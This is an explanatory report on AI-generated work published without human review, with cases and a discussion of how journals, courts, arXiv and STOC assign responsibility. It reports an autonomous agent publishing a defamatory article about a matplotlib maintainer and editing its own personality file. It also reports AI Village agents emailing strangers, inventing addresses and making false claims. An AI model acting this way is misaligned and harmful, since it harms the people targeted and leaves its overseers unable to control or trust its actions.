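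The agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found at least seven performance improvements the project had accepted, one of which gave a smaller speed-up than the agent's. It wrote an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy, insecurity and prejudice, published it on its website, and posted a link under the closed request. The first link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted another. Shambaugh says the article presented invented details as fact and used personal information the agent had found elsewhere on the web. The agent later published an apology but left the original article online.

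Shambaugh responded publicly on 12 February and asked for help tracing the operator. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh published the results on The Shamblog. They show activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this period. Shambaugh asked anyone who recognised the agent as theirs to prove it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts.

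The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. They described the agent as a social experiment to test whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could have reconstructed its activity. The operator had told it to find bugs, fix them, and manage its own schedule. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They say they didn't order the article or read it before it was published. By their account, when the agent told them about the angry reaction, they replied only that it should act more professionally.

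The operator had also told the agent to blog often, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. They therefore learned what the agent had done from its published posts, and could review the work only after it was public.

### What rests on the operator's word

The operator also shared the "soul" document, a text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator doesn't know when some of the more combative lines appeared.

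| Claim | Public evidence | Operator's word |
|---|---|---|
| The account attacked Shambaugh after he closed its request | The article, the comments and GitHub's timestamps | Not needed |
| Software ran the account | 59 hours of regular activity; long posts in quick succession | Confirms it and describes the set-up |
| Nobody ordered the attack | An apology and no further attacks, which make deliberate trolling less likely | The only direct evidence |
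| Nobody read the article before it appeared | None | The only direct evidence |
| The soul document is genuine | The agent posted the same text, without the last few lines | The operator's copy |

The evidence in the last row is weaker than it looks. The operator could post to the agent's blog, so the two matching copies came from accounts under one person's control and don't confirm each other. The agent also wrote that its operator's guidance came only after the incident, but Shambaugh gives this comment little weight because the agent said in the same discussion that it had deployed itself.

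As on Moltbook, regular timing is good evidence of automation, but a person could have sent a ten-word instruction at any point in the 59 hours without changing the pattern. The harness's log of messages to the agent before the article appeared would be the best evidence of whether anyone did, but Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond GitHub's.

In his final account on The Shamblog, Shambaugh gives a 75% probability that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it or prompted it in a chat session. These are personal judgements, and others were more doubtful. When the story broke, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said that the information then online could not show whether Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. The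 GitHub data have since made it much less likely that Rathbun was a person. In support of that possibility, Shambaugh also cites an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook. This appears to be Li's figure for irregular posting, which cannot show that humans were posing as bots.

The best-established failure of supervision came after publication. The operator says they knew about the reaction to the attack, yet the agent kept submitting code to other projects for days. They have never explained why they let it continue. Shambaugh did most of the work to repair the damage himself, spending hours on a rebuttal. He already knew what OpenClaw was and recognised that the author was an agent, which many people in his position would not have done. He eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

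### Invented quotations in a news story

On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that included quotations Shambaugh had never said or written. The article appeared under the names of two real reporters.

One of them, Benj Edwards, took responsibility. He had been working with a fever and had first tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog with an experimental tool based on Claude Code. The tool ran into trouble, which Techdirt attributes to the blog's protection against AI crawlers. Edwards then used ChatGPT and, as he explained on Bluesky, mistook its paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. The false quotations therefore came from a chatbot, not from the agent-based tool. Edwards said that people wrote the article itself.

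Evidently nobody compared the quotations with the blog post, although it was public. The second bylined author either did not check those sentences or did not check them effectively. Anyone could prove the mistake by searching the blog for the quoted words and finding them missing.

Shambaugh noticed and said so publicly. According to 404 Media, Ars Technica removed the article the same day, though TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later. On 15 February the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised in Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), acknowledged a breach of the site's rules, and reported finding no similar problems in recent work. The company later fired Edwards, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* first reported.

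Shambaugh still wanted the original text restored with a specific explanation. Some readers had taken the retraction to mean that the agent's attack never happened. But he praised Ars Technica for admitting its mistake. Readers knew whom to hold to account, whereas at that point he couldn't find out who ran Rathbun.

According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, the New York Times made a similar mistake. It attributed a quotation to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, that was really an AI-generated summary of his views. A chatbot can produce such a summary, so we need not assume that an agent was working alone. Editors may have read the article closely for its argument and style, but nobody successfully checked the quotation against a recording or transcript, which would not have contained those words.

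Evidence of AI use is not enough by itself to show that work was published with little or no review. The Australian site Crikey removed a series of articles because a writer had used ChatGPT in editing them, against the site's policy, but the writer may still have read every sentence several times.

### Thank-you emails nobody asked for

AI Village is a project run by the non-profit Sage in which several AI agents, each with its own computer and email account, pursue goals set by the organisers. Sage publishes transcripts of what the agents do. On 22 December 2025, the organisers asked ten agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it.

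AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) describes a week in which AI agents mostly sent thank-you emails to programmers, teachers and other strangers. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts but received only one confirmed positive reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs, so their score under the organisers' rule was one. The source includes an AI-written summary of the week, with a warning that the summary may contain mistakes.

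The transcripts give firmer evidence about one email, which Claude Opus 4.5 sent to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go. Willison (2025) used them to reconstruct the events in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. At 18:37 UTC on 25 December, the agent reported finding Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, which reveals the author's email address even if their profile hides it. Six minutes later it had sent the message. It then confirmed that Gmail had displayed a notice and that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59. Both checks concerned whether the email had been sent, and no person approved the email.

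The email identified its author as an AI and named the project, so Pike wasn't deceived, but he was still furious and said so publicly. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop." Another programmer, Dan Abramov, told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness and asked them to pass the message on.

The organisers responded within a day. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited emails, then ruled out comments and code contributions on GitHub. He told Willison that they probably should have done this sooner. The project had already had a warning in November, when it reported that its agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, mostly to addresses the agents had made up. Most of the emails contained errors, inventions or possibly lies. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*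 gives the example of an agent that claimed the charity Heifer had fully adopted a tool the agents had built.

Binksmith thought the Christmas emails had wasted little of anyone's time, and defended the experiment as a way to learn how agents pursue open-ended goals. Willison objected that people outside the experiment had never agreed to take part, and wanted a person to review such emails before they were sent. This would have been manageable, since even if all 157 acts had been emails, a reviewer spending 30 seconds on each would have needed less than 80 minutes over four days.

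An instruction not to send email is weaker than a technical block. Willison at first wondered why the organisers didn't disable the accounts, then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a new one elsewhere. The two measures work best together. The agents did follow the new instructions. They built a form for people to request help, asked Binksmith to approve it, and spent the afternoon checking for a reply, but none came.

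Willison could reconstruct the email without anyone's cooperation because the log was already public. But publishing a log doesn't mean anyone is following it, and in this case the recipients were the first to object.

### The false Caroline Williams

On 19 June 2026, the news section of *Science* published an article about how the heartbeat affects the brain, under the name of Caroline Williams, a British science journalist who hadn't written it. Someone had taken her name and examples of her published work, sold the story and collected the fee.

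The impostor also emailed scientists Williams knew, asking for quotations, and pitched stories to other magazines. Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, traces the discovery to a pitch that reached *Nature* on 24 August. Two editors there, one of whom knew Williams, exchanged several emails with the impostor before becoming suspicious. The features editor, Brendan Maher, warned Williams, and she posted screenshots on LinkedIn. An editor at *Science* saw her warnings, and on 16 September the journal replaced the article with a statement about the impersonation.

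The records in this case are emails, the published article, and a payment that might still identify the recipient. Williams reported the matter to the police, who quickly closed the case. John Travis, managing news editor of *Science*, told the Columbia Journalism Review for its article *Fake Caroline* that his team had dealt with the impostor only by email.

AI probably wrote much of the text. The detector Pangram classified the pitch to *Nature* as entirely AI-generated, and an analysis of the pitch and first draft sent to *Science* also pointed to heavy use of AI. But detectors make mistakes, and Cutts says there is no conclusive evidence. Even a perfect detector couldn't show whether an agent ran the whole fraud or a person pasted each email into a chatbot. The *Review* describes the impostor as "a person (or persons)", and the known facts can be explained without an agent acting alone.

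If a person did direct the fraud, the impostor may have supervised the work closely, perhaps reading every email before sending it. *Science* also edited the article, and the *Review* calls the published story accurate, although two of its quotations came from other writers' work. The unwatched and unreviewed shares could therefore both be close to zero, even though readers were misled about who wrote the article. Neither measure covers whether the person named on the work agreed to be named.

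That harm was also hard to undo. Williams told the *Review* that she had no idea how many editors might now have mentally blacklisted her. Cutts found an almost word-for-word copy of the story on another website, which the statement in *Science* did not affect. By October a second journalist had discovered an impostor. In *The age of impersonators and AI*, Looi (2026) reported hearing that *Science* now insisted on a video call with every writer.

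### Why nobody knows how common this is

In the cases of Shambaugh, Pike and Williams, someone outside the operation was the first to notice the problem, after publication, and it was often someone the problem had harmed. A brief, targeted check before publication would probably have prevented most of the damage. Ars Technica needed only to compare a few sentences with a blog post, *Science* to phone the supposed author, and Rathbun's operator to read one article.

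The people who noticed were also unusually able to get attention. Shambaugh understood coding agents, Pike is famous among programmers, and Williams had a friend at *Nature*. Other cases are discovered by luck. Tobitt reports that the Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of a fake columnist only when an invoice arrived in a different name. A little-known person falsely accused by an agent may have no audience, or may never learn that an agent wrote the accusation.

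Errors that harm no identifiable person are even less likely to surface. The overnight report harms no identifiable person, so it would probably never appear in a collection of cases like these.

Collections of incidents have these gaps too. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) is one of several reports filed under the single entry for the matplotlib attack, so counting reports would exaggerate the number of events. The database also misses any incident that nobody submits. Tobitt asks readers to send in mistakes that are missing from the list. In November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, the researcher Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by agents.

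A collection of 50 such cases would imply a total of 500 if one in ten comes to light, or 50,000 if one in a thousand does. Calculating a rate would also require the number of articles, emails and code changes that agents published without review and without trouble, which nobody has counted. A rise in known cases could mean that agents are causing more harm, that people are using more of them, or just that journalists have started looking.

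Maxim Topaz and colleagues searched papers indexed in PubMed, a database of medical research, for references to works that don't exist. They found such references in one paper in 277 in 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. These are true rates because the researchers examined a defined set of papers, including those nobody had complained about. But they don't measure how often work goes unreviewed, since a paper can have correct references and an analysis that nobody checked.

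To measure that, researchers would have to randomly sample published work and ask the people who signed it for evidence of what they had reviewed. Those who had checked nothing would probably be the least likely to reply.

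## What professions require of the person who signs

Professions rarely require the person who signs to show what they reviewed. Their rules on AI mostly combine four other requirements: the signer must disclose the AI's part, certify the work, show that they understand it, and stay available to correct it. A signer can meet all four without checking the work properly.

| Requirement | What it shows if the person is honest | How to meet it without real review |
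|---|---|---|
| Disclose the AI's part | Which tools contributed, and to what | Paste the same sentence into every paper |
| Certify the work | Someone accepted responsibility on stated terms | Sign without reading |
| Show understanding | The person can explain the parts they were asked about | Study a summary written by the AI |
| Stay available | Readers can reach someone who will fix errors | Publish first and wait for complaints |

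### Disclosing the AI's part

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors to describe any AI assistance in both the cover letter and the paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, also wants authors to name the tool and explain how they used it. Authors submitting to the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, must disclose substantive use of AI but not grammar corrections or light editing of their own text. The organisers also suggest including an "AI methodology" paragraph in every paper, even if the authors used no AI. That is sensible, because without a statement readers can't tell whether the authors used no AI or forgot to mention it.

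Software projects disagree about whether contributors should disclose their use of AI. The Linux kernel project, in its guidance on coding assistants, asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and model version. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template that any project can adopt, forbids notes about AI tools. It leaves contributors free to run what they like on their own machines, but requires them to test and understand every change and describe it in their own words. This policy removes the labels that some researchers use to count AI contributions, though a maintainer who cares only about the quality of a change loses little.

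Even a truthful disclosure can leave out what a reader most needs to know. The overnight researcher could write "the author used an AI agent to analyse the data" without telling readers that the agent had dropped 212 incomplete records. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) criticises journals for asking whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. Trattner proposes a short record, kept during the work, that would let others check those choices. An agent could easily draft this record, but someone would still have to check that it included the choices that mattered.

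Most authors who use AI don't seem to disclose it at all. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, in a 2025 study of journals' AI policies, searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that explicitly disclosed AI use, or 0.1%. For comparison, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated from changes in vocabulary that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. If the same share applied to He and Bu's papers, fewer than one in a hundred authors who used AI disclosed it:

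disclosure rate = share of papers that disclose AI use ÷ share that used AI = 0.1% ÷ 13.5% ≈ 0.75%

The two samples cover different fields and years, so this is only a rough figure. Some authors may also have used AI just to polish their English, which many policies exempt. But the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain it. He and Bu also found that AI use grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one.

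In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Antoniak (2026) reports a substantial increase in AI text on arXiv, the main site where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers publicly before peer review. Review articles, which summarise earlier research, were more likely to contain AI text than other papers, and arXiv has stopped accepting unpublished ones in computer science. But there were almost six times as many AI-generated papers of other kinds, so the ban doesn't affect most AI-generated papers.

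Some researchers may not disclose AI use because the rules confuse them. Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, reports a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about when they should disclose it. Oxford University Press rewrote its guidelines in response. Clearer rules won't help with authors who expect disclosure to make reviewers suspicious and know that nobody can prove they used AI.

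### Certifying the work

A certification goes further than a disclosure because the person who signs it accepts responsibility for something specific. In *AI and Responsible Authorship*, Pennock describes scientific authorship in these terms and sees the author's main job as authorising the paper as a fair representation of the evidence, with writing the text mattering less. By that standard, someone could be a responsible author of a report drafted entirely by an agent, provided they had looked at the evidence.

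Some certifications cover the right to submit work but not its quality. Many open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, use the Developer Certificate of Origin, which a contributor accepts by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to a change. By doing so, they certify that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. They don't promise that the code works or that they have tested it. The standard software for recording changes can add the line automatically.

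The Linux kernel's guidance forbids AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human must also review all AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for the contribution. The certificate doesn't require review, so the guidance had to add that duty. Review can't fully support the certification, because a model may reproduce someone else's licensed code without marking it, and a contributor who reads every line may still not recognise it.

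American lawyers certify much more. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a document in a federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that its factual claims have supporting evidence, or are likely to after investigation. The lawyer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Whoever signs has this duty, even if a junior colleague or an AI did the research.

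In February 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming applied this to three lawyers for plaintiffs suing Walmart. Their filing cited nine cases, eight of which didn't exist. The lawyer who had found the cases with an AI tool was fined $3,000 and lost permission to appear in the case. The other two had allowed their signatures on the filing without reading it, and were fined $1,000 each. Neither had used the AI, so they were fined for what this report calls an unreviewed share of 100%.

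Judges have since tried harsher penalties. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not deterring lawyers from citing invented cases. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She relied on the court's inherent powers, because Rule 11 doesn't cover filings about the exchange of evidence before trial.

Rule 11 has an advantage over most certifications because the opposing lawyer is paid to find mistakes. An invented case is also easy to expose because anyone can look it up. A lawyer who cites real cases but lets an AI misdescribe them is harder to catch, and one whose AI missed an important precedent is harder still. Courts therefore mostly sanction lawyers for skipping the quickest check, which is looking up whether a cited case exists.

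Newsrooms leave more to internal discipline. Under the Associated Press's standards on generative AI, first issued in 2023, journalists must treat anything an AI produces as "unvetted source material". A reporter would have to check an AI's version of a quotation against the original, which nobody at Ars Technica successfully did. The agency has also long given journalists a byline only if they gathered information in the place named at the top of the story. Readers therefore know from the byline that the journalist reported from there, but they have to trust that the story was checked.

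### arXiv's penalties

arXiv permits AI as a tool if authors disclose it and the paper meets the server's scholarly standards. Its penalty applies to authors who evidently didn't check the output. According to CERN Courier (2026), an author risks a year's suspension if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. After the year is up, some authors may have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times, before the restrictions end.

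All co-authors usually share responsibility, so each has a reason to read the paper. arXiv makes an exception for people who never agreed to be listed, as Caroline Williams never agreed to the article in *Science*. If the paper came from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the collaboration to find and sanction whoever posted it, rather than suspend every member.

The high standard of proof protects honest authors from unreliable AI detectors. It also lets an author avoid suspension by spending a few minutes checking the references against a database and deleting any leftover instructions. The overnight report might contain only genuine references and no trace of a prompt, in which case arXiv's rule would not apply to it.

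arXiv and STOC also limit how much one person can submit. Since October 2026, arXiv has accepted at most two papers from a researcher in a calendar month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Gault (2026) reports that submissions had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the volunteer moderators couldn't keep up. A small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of their time.

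The limit had little visible effect in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts the October total at 42,000 new papers, 4% more than in September, although October is a day longer and the daily average rose by less than 1%. The total might have risen further without the limit, and most researchers were presumably never near it. openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) reports more AI-assisted submissions than before on its biology and medicine servers, but nothing like the surge elsewhere.

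Limits of this kind give people time to review, but don't make them use it. An author who used to sign ten papers a month without reading them can sign two under the limit and still not read them.

### Showing that you understand it

Some institutions ask contributors to demonstrate that they understand their work. Matplotlib's rule on new code is one example, and the *Human Responsible* template likewise excludes code that a contributor can't explain line by line. The template also requires contributors to reproduce any problem before they report it. This check is useful because an agent can produce a plausible report about a bug that doesn't exist.

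STOC has the most elaborate requirements. Its programme committee worries that AI makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and that authors will then be unable to answer basic questions on stage. For 2027, every listed author must be human, nobody may appear on more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The committee wants authors to be willing to stand behind their work and to submit finished papers instead of rushed drafts.

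Authors must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. They may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. The organisers treat a paper with no video as withdrawn. Reviewers needn't watch the video, but may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This gives authors a strong reason to prepare, but it could also penalise someone who understands the proof well and explains it badly.

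Checking every video in full would take a lot of time. The public list of submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had expected. If every paper has a video of the required length, the talks total 555 to 833 hours. Each of the committee's 99 members would have to watch six to eight hours of video for every talk to be seen once. The committee expects reviewers to use the videos mainly when they suspect that the authors don't understand their paper.

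A recording is also a weaker test than a conversation, because nobody can interrupt to ask why a step is necessary. An author could have an AI write a script, practise it for an afternoon and perform it convincingly. Five minutes of live questions would probably reveal more than half an hour of prepared explanation, but the organisers would have to schedule 1,665 calls.

An author can understand a piece of work without having checked it. They may be able to explain the strategy of a sixty-page proof but have missed an error on page 41. Conversely, software can verify a proof that no human can explain. STOC's video is meant to address this lack of understanding, since the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other. In data analysis, missed errors are the more dangerous problem. The overnight researcher could give an excellent talk on the statistical method without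 knowing that 212 records were missing.

### Staying available to correct it

The ICMJE requires an author to have contributed substantially to the work, drafted it or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for it. The ICMJE and COPE exclude AI tools from authorship because an AI can't take responsibility. COPE adds that an AI can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright agreements.

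*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) says that after publication, accountable authors should answer questions from scientists and the public, share their data and code, correct or retract the paper if necessary, and respond to allegations of misconduct. Authors can easily promise this when they publish, but it becomes clear whether they will keep the promise only later, when someone asks about a result.

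An author who never read the paper could keep this promise by correcting each error as soon as a reader reports it. That may be good enough for a blog post, but it is not for a medical study, whose readers may act on an error before anyone reports it. It also leaves the checking to readers, who never agreed to do it. The operator of MJ Rathbun did not do even this much, since for days Scott Shambaugh had nobody to write to.

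Resnik and colleagues therefore make accountability one of three duties, along with disclosing the agent's contribution, including its name, version and exact role, and overseeing the agent carefully. Only oversight requires anyone to look at the work before publication. They recommend treating the agent like a graduate student, expecting mistakes and giving critical feedback at each stage. They answer the objection that this defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent by saying that efficiency shouldn't come at the expense of rigour, and that agents have already deleted files and shared confidential information. This is a good reason to check the decisive steps, but a weaker one to supervise every stage of routine work. Resnik and colleagues accept that some kinds of research may eventually become highly automated.

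They also argue that using AI for research without reviewing its output is reckless. A scientist might object that universities don't usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for a student's misconduct. But in that case the student can be held responsible, whereas if the scientist isn't responsible for an agent's work, nobody is.

It is hard to tell how many scientists fulfil the duty of oversight. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT. On average, the academics asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when the task needed more expertise. They may have carefully checked the rest of the output outside the chat, and some of the follow-ups were probably requests for different wording. All three researchers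 work for OpenAI or are paid by it. The academics had signed up for a special plan, so others may behave differently.

### The case for naming an AI as author

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring each paper to name an AI system as first author. Human co-authors were optional, and AI systems also reviewed the submissions. Authors had to rate how much of the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing came from AI.

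The main argument for this is honesty. If an agent did nearly all the work, listing only a human as author misinforms readers about who did it and gives that person credit they didn't earn. A ban may even encourage authors to conceal how much the AI did, since disclosing it would reveal how little they did themselves. Resnik and colleagues discuss a version of this, the "no eligible authors" problem, in which the AI is barred from authorship and no human has contributed enough to qualify.

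Their reply is that humans should contribute more. If no human has contributed enough by the end, someone could still audit the data, reproduce the experiments or propose another interpretation. This is a good answer for anyone who wants reliable papers, because the authorship rule then requires someone to review the work. But it does not cover an agent's finding that is correct, useful and already finished. Someone has to be able to publish that finding, and it would be silly to invent a task for a human just to fill the author line.

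Resnik and colleagues base most of their case on moral agency. They argue that an author must understand moral duties and be motivated to act on them, and that current AI systems lack the properties this requires, such as consciousness and emotions like guilt. They acknowledge that this is controversial and that future systems might qualify. But the rule against AI authorship can be justified more simply. An author's name on a paper assigns credit and identifies whom readers can contact. A model could perhaps deserve the credit, but it can't retract a paper two years later if the company has withdrawn it, and a suspension from arXiv wouldn't matter to it.

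A compromise would name the AI as an author and make a human answer for the whole paper. Some writers favour this because nobody can reliably tell human text from AI text. Resnik and colleagues respond that authorship rules have always been hard to enforce, and that this never made ghost-writing acceptable. Their reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the compromise would do harm. A better objection is that a detailed statement of the AI's role would tell readers the same thing without giving the humans another author to blame. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* proposes a scale for describing that role, with the AI as tool, assistant, collaborator or autonomous discoverer, and matches each level to a form of credit. The ratings at Agents4Science were more informative than its author lists because they also described the AI's role in detail.

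### The overnight report under these rules

Suppose the overnight researcher submits the report to a journal that imposes all four requirements. They disclose that an agent ran the analysis and wrote the draft. They certify that the results are accurate, and they believe this because they reran the calculations for 24 of the 30 findings. They explain the method well in a video and give an email address for questions. The journal then publishes the paper, which still describes the wrong population.

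Small changes to each requirement would have given the researcher a better chance of finding the error. If the journal had wanted a list of the choices the agent made about the data, as Trattner suggests, the deletion at 23:40 would have belonged near the top. If an editor had asked how many records the original file contained and how many the analysis used, the researcher would have had to check, and would have found a difference of 212. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, similarly argues that anyone who hands data analysis to an agent needs to know which methods it used, which files it accessed and whether the results can be reproduced.

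光明日报's *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026) describes how Zhu Chen, an economist at China Agricultural University, divides a study among agents in seven stages. At the end, her system produces the complete code so that a researcher can rerun the analysis from the original data and check that the results match the report. Rerunning the code would catch invented numbers, but it would not by itself catch the missing records, because the agent's code would drop them again. To catch those, the researcher would have to read the data-cleaning code or write their own.

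The researcher's claim to authorship under the ICMJE's criteria is also doubtful. They supplied the question and the data, approved the report and will answer for it, but the three hours of recalculation may not count as critical review.

The journal could replace the general certification with a specific one, such as "I recalculated 24 of the 30 findings from a file the agent had cleaned. Nobody checked the cleaning." A dishonest author could still lie, but would have to invent particular checks that might conflict with the log. Writing that nobody checked the cleaning might also prompt an honest author to check it before submitting.

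## Who is responsible when nobody reviewed the work

Suppose a charity relies on the overnight report, spends $100,000 on the wrong programme, and wants to know whom to blame. Subagent B dropped the 212 records, but nobody can punish it. The researcher was asleep and never asked for the deletion. The company that built the model had never seen the dataset. Each excuse is partly reasonable, but if we accept them all, nobody is responsible for the mistake.

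### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this can happen with machines that learn while they work. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between suitable alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict everything it will do, so they lack the knowledge and control to prevent some of its mistakes.
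3. Nobody else has more control over the machine than they do.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those mistakes.

Whoever controls an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down their house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Learning machines upset this division because no manual can describe exactly what they will do. In one of Matthias's examples, an office lift that adjusts itself to traffic strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

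Matthias also anticipates something like the overnight run. He notes that software agents act out of their creator's sight, so the creator may learn of a fault only much later. He doubts that human checkers can solve the problem, and gives the example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If there were enough pathologists to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine.

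This argument doesn't excuse the researcher for the report. The models behind current agents usually don't learn during a run, but their behaviour is still hard to predict, so a modified version of the second premise still holds. But the researcher didn't need to predict the agents' behaviour to control what was published. The researcher could not have known at 22:00 that subagent B would drop the records, but could have found out in the morning by reading line 5 of the log. The researcher was also an expert, whereas the patients in Matthias's example had no expert available.

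The email that the agent sent at 02:10 is closer to what Matthias had in mind. If it had contained something harmful, a review later that morning would have been too late to stop it. The argument for a responsibility gap is therefore strongest for actions that take effect before anyone could check them, and weak for work that sits in a folder until a person decides to publish it.

### Blame for the earlier choice

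A common reply is that the researcher is responsible even for the email, because they chose at 22:00 to let the agents act without asking. A driver who falls asleep has no control when the car crashes, but we still blame them for driving while exhausted.

This works well when the person could have foreseen the general kind of harm. They don't need to have predicted that subagent B would drop 212 records at 23:40. Dropping incomplete records is very common in data analysis, so anyone who lets an agent clean a dataset should expect something like it.

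The reply fails when the earlier choice was reasonable. Suppose the researcher had used well-tested settings, forbidden all contact with strangers, and limited the agent to one harmless folder, and the agent still caused damage in a way nobody had seen before. Blaming the researcher for delegating would then be blaming them for bad luck. Matthias describes a similar case, in which a technician steering a vehicle on Mars, with poor visibility and signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, loses it in a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost.

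Responsibility for taking a risk may also differ from responsibility for what follows. Two researchers might use the same settings and skip the same check, but one agent cleans the data properly while the other drops the 212 records. Both were equally careless, so their choices can't explain why only one deserves blame for a wrong report. Matthias makes a similar distinction when he concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as separate from responsibility for the particular failure. Some people will accept that luck affects how much blame we deserve. Those who don't can still say that the unlucky researcher owes readers a correction, since accountability doesn't depend on blame.

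The reply is also less convincing when many people each contributed a little to the lack of review. The developer might make auto-approve the default, a university might set a tight deadline, and a professor might ask for ten reports instead of two. The researcher then skips a check that would have taken an hour. Each choice may be defensible by itself, and it isn't obvious that the researcher should take all the blame.

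### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises the opposite concern to a responsibility gap, that blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

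One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor, and much of the early blame fell on them.

The two worries are related, because an institution that can't find anyone with real control may hold the nearest person responsible, and a named person is easy to find. But not every signatory is a scapegoat. The overnight researcher picked the settings, had the log, understood the analysis and could have published a day later. The lawyers in Wyoming whom a judge fined for signing a filing they hadn't read could have read it before signing.

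It would be different if a company employed a junior analyst to sign ten such reports a day. At 400 actions per report, the analyst would have to check 4,000 actions in an eight-hour day, which leaves about seven seconds for each, even without reading the reports. If the analyst also can't delay publication, the signature lets the company blame the analyst without giving the analyst any more control. The company should then take most of the blame, even though the analyst signed.

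### Does a person with 400 actions to review have control?

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a more precise test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and they set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
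- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the agent, so it can be under meaningful control even when it runs unattended overnight. Watching an agent is also not enough to give a person meaningful control over it.

The overnight run probably fails the tracking condition. The researcher wanted to describe everyone in the dataset, and subagent B dropped people with incomplete records without checking whether this would change the result. An auditor could test this by restarting the subagent with data in which nearly all the incomplete records belong to people over 70. A subagent that tracked the researcher's reasons would report the problem instead of removing most of the oldest people.

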